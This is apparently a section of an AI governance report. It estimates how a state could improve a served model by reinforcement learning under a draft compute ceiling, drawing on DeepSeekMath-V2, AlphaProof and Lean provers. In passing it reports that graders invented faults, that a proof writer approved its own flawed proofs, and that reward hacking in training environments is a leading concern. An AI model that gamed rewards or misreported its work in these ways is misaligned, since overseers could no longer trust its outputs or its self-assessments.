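DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it had no reliable way to check them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language, then used the grader to train a model to write such proofs.

The team collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The team initially trained the grader with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the mathematicians' scores.

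A grader could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it cited. So the mathematicians also scored the grader's written criticisms, and the team trained a second grader on those scores to check whether the cited faults were real. Training the first grader with this check raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the second grader, without making its scores less accurate.

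The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assigned score × quality of its self-criticism)

When the grader gives a proof 0, the writer gets no reward if it claimed the proof was perfect, but up to 0.24 if it also gave the proof 0 and explained the flaw well. The writer therefore gains by admitting a mistake, but gains much more by finding a correct proof. Before this training, the writer tended to approve its own proofs even when the separate grader could easily find errors in them.

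As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the grader needed new labels to train on. The team had the grader examine each new proof many times and used the second grader to confirm any faults. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest score, and one with no confirmed faults got a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling, and spot checks agreed well with expert judgment.

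Repeated grading can find subtle errors if the grader notices them at least sometimes. If it notices a flaw in one reading out of ten, it will miss that flaw in all 64 readings only about once in 850 cases. Repetition does not help with kinds of flaw that the grader never recognises, and further rounds of training would then reward them. The expert spot checks guard against this, so the two automated rounds do not prove that the loop could run alone indefinitely.

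The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The IMO result is more convincing because solutions to the 2024 Putnam had been public for most of a year when the model appeared.

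DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best example here of a learned checker supporting large gains on hard problems. It needed expert graders and a subject in which experts mostly agree on what counts as an error.

### AlphaProof and the Lean checker

Google DeepMind avoided the grading problem by having its system, AlphaProof, write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which combines a 3-billion-parameter network with an AlphaZero-style tree search. The search can work because Lean displays what remains to be proved after each step.

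Lean can check proofs but does not supply problems to prove, and mathematics has no single starting position from which all problems follow. The AlphaProof team therefore used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems, written by people in ordinary language, into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations changed the meaning of the original problem. This did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the altered statement. Lean would check the attempt correctly, so translation errors never became errors in the training labels.

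Before the network started learning from its own proofs, it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The main reinforcement learning run took the equivalent of about 80,000 days on a single Google chip, 19 times as much chip time as R1-Zero.

By the end of this run, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search each. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. This is some of the strongest evidence that training with an exact checker can take a system beyond what its earlier versions could practically do, not just make it faster.

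For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on them before trying again. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Its combined score with a separate geometry system was equivalent to a silver medal, though the computation took days and contestants get only hours.

### New results in 2025 and 2026

Later systems soon passed AlphaProof. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, which both write Lean proofs, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. AxiomProver and a third system, Harmonic's Aristotle, have each written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

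The Erdős problems matter more for self-training than the Putnam does, because open problems have no answer key. Lean can certify a solution without one, so a training set built with it isn't limited to what people already know. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually far easier than checking the proof.

Larger projects have needed more human help. Two experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to write a Lean proof of the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and in another project a mathematician spent ten days guiding the formal proof of a result in mathematical physics.

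These results are weaker evidence about what a recipient could achieve by self-training. Aristotle, for example, combines a fine-tuned model with tree search and an informal reasoning stage, so its results can't be credited to self-training alone. An older served model with the same proof checker might do much worse.

### The supply of problems and reward environments

All the systems since AlphaZero relied on problems that people had written. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning, and mathematics and programming contests have made many such problems public. A recipient can collect these cheaply and use an older model to help build checkers. For 7,655 contest problems with no public test cases, DeepSeek had its earlier model V2.5 write programs that generate tests, then used known correct and incorrect solutions to select the tests that worked.

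Tasks that resemble real work are much scarcer. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that tests of AI agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. AI companies therefore buy reward environments from specialised suppliers. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year.

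Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment suppliers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Demand was growing for environments built around office tasks, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. Reward hacking was a leading concern, and preventing it takes many rounds of revision. The interviewees also found it hard to produce more environments without lowering quality.

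Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that companies should pay for high-quality tasks, because the computing used on a task can easily cost more than writing it. Mechanize has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its estimate assumes 64 attempts per task at 500,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run and $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16, which reduces the figures to $120 and $600. That is still expensive for one task, and ten thousand such tasks, at five runs each, would use $6 million of computing.

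Models can write some training environments themselves, which reduces the cost, but someone still has to check that the scoring is right. A recipient could therefore afford to train a model for mathematics and contest programming long before it could afford to train one for a wide range of office work.

### Returns on more reinforcement learning

Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, report that AI companies now get major gains in capability from using more compute for reinforcement learning, and that scaling it further is the companies' main focus. It is unclear how quickly the returns diminish. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says there is little public data on this. It thinks reinforcement learning methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

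Gains level off quickly in small experiments. In a run by Yue, Chen and colleagues, most of the gain on new problems came in the first third of training, though a larger and more varied set of problems might have prolonged the gains.

AlphaProof gives a better idea of the compute needed at scale, although for search rather than training. Increasing the search on each problem from two minutes to 12 hours on one chip, a factor of 360, raised its scores on two sets of competition problems by a little over 10 percentage points. Training on variants of each problem added another 15 points but took up to hundreds of chip-days per problem. A recipient with a fixed amount of hardware would run out of compute for further gains well before a leading company would.

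### How much computing one round takes

To estimate roughly what a recipient could do, suppose it has a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters for every token. If it makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, averaging 4,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 64 billion tokens across 16 million attempts.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to change each weight. So:

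| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generate all attempts | 2 × 32 billion × 64 billion | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| Train on the best tenth | 6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Train on every attempt | 6 × 32 billion × 64 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |

The second row corresponds to filtered sampling and the third to reinforcement learning. The estimate leaves out the checker and the extra work of handling long texts, so the real totals would be somewhat higher.

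By the same rule, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would come to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP if they averaged 10,000 tokens. This is probably too low because it leaves out some of the computation. R1-Zero's chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^23 operations at full speed, but chips in reinforcement learning spend much of their time waiting for data, so the actual total was lower. The whole run stayed below the 10^23 ceiling that MIRI's draft sets for post-training unless the chips averaged more than about 28% of full speed. A ceiling of that size would therefore probably not have stopped the best-known success of this method, although it would have prevented training the base model.

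### Whether generation counts as training

In the filtered-sampling version of the calculation, generation uses more than three quarters of the compute. The recipient can run about 81 rounds if the 10^23 ceiling applies only to training, but 18 if it also covers generation. For reinforcement learning on every attempt, including generation only reduces the number of rounds from eight to six.

The difference grows as the problems get harder. If the recipient keeps a share f of its attempts, generation takes 1/(3f) times as much computing as training. That is about 3.3 times as much if it keeps one attempt in ten, and about 330 times as much if it keeps one in a thousand. The problems most likely to make the recipient's model more capable than the served model are those the served model almost never solves, and a recipient working on them would do nearly all of its computing in generation, which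 a limit on training doesn't cover.

Counting all generation would cause a different problem, because it would restrict ordinary use of the model, which the agreement had promised as a benefit. A national AI service that gave a million people 2,000 tokens each per day would generate 64 billion tokens in about a month.

If drafters instead counted only generation that produces training data, inspectors would need records of the sampling, because the final dataset contains the 1.6 million solutions the recipient kept but doesn't show how many attempts the recipient discarded. With hosted access, the host already has those records and can set a price. At Mechanize's $15 per million tokens, the 64 billion tokens would cost $960,000, which a state could afford but would find hard to hide from the seller.

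Enforcement is much harder when the recipient runs the model itself. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on running models. Companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model on its own systems.

### Chips built for running models

In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued against letting Chinese companies buy 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. It said developers now use such chips to produce synthetic training data and run reinforcement learning, so chips used to run models also help develop them. The H20 had mostly escaped American export controls because it is relatively slow at training, but IFP estimated that it generates text 20% faster than the banned H100. IFP recommended that export limits also cover memory bandwidth, which largely determines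 how fast a chip can generate text. Soon after IFP published the piece, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had moved to restrict H20 sales.

Somala's *Ban the H20* goes further by describing a feedback loop with continuous gains, in which reasoning models write data that improves the next base model, which then becomes a better reasoning model. DeepSeek did the first part of this with R1. The claim of continuous gains is less certain, since R1's extra cycle added little in mathematics.

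According to Somala's figures, chips typically reach 30% to 50% of their full speed in training but only about 10% when generating text, because they spend so long fetching data from memory. If the recipient in the calculation above had 16 H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities, generating its 16 million attempts would take about 30 days. Training on the best tenth, at 40% of full speed, would take about two days.

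An agreement that let the recipient run models but withheld hardware suited to training would therefore still let it do 30 of those 32 days' work. For the other two, it would need to find training hardware or someone willing to do the training for it. Reinforcement learning on every attempt would need about 22 days of training as well, with new attempts after each update, so separating the two kinds of hardware would be a much more serious obstacle.
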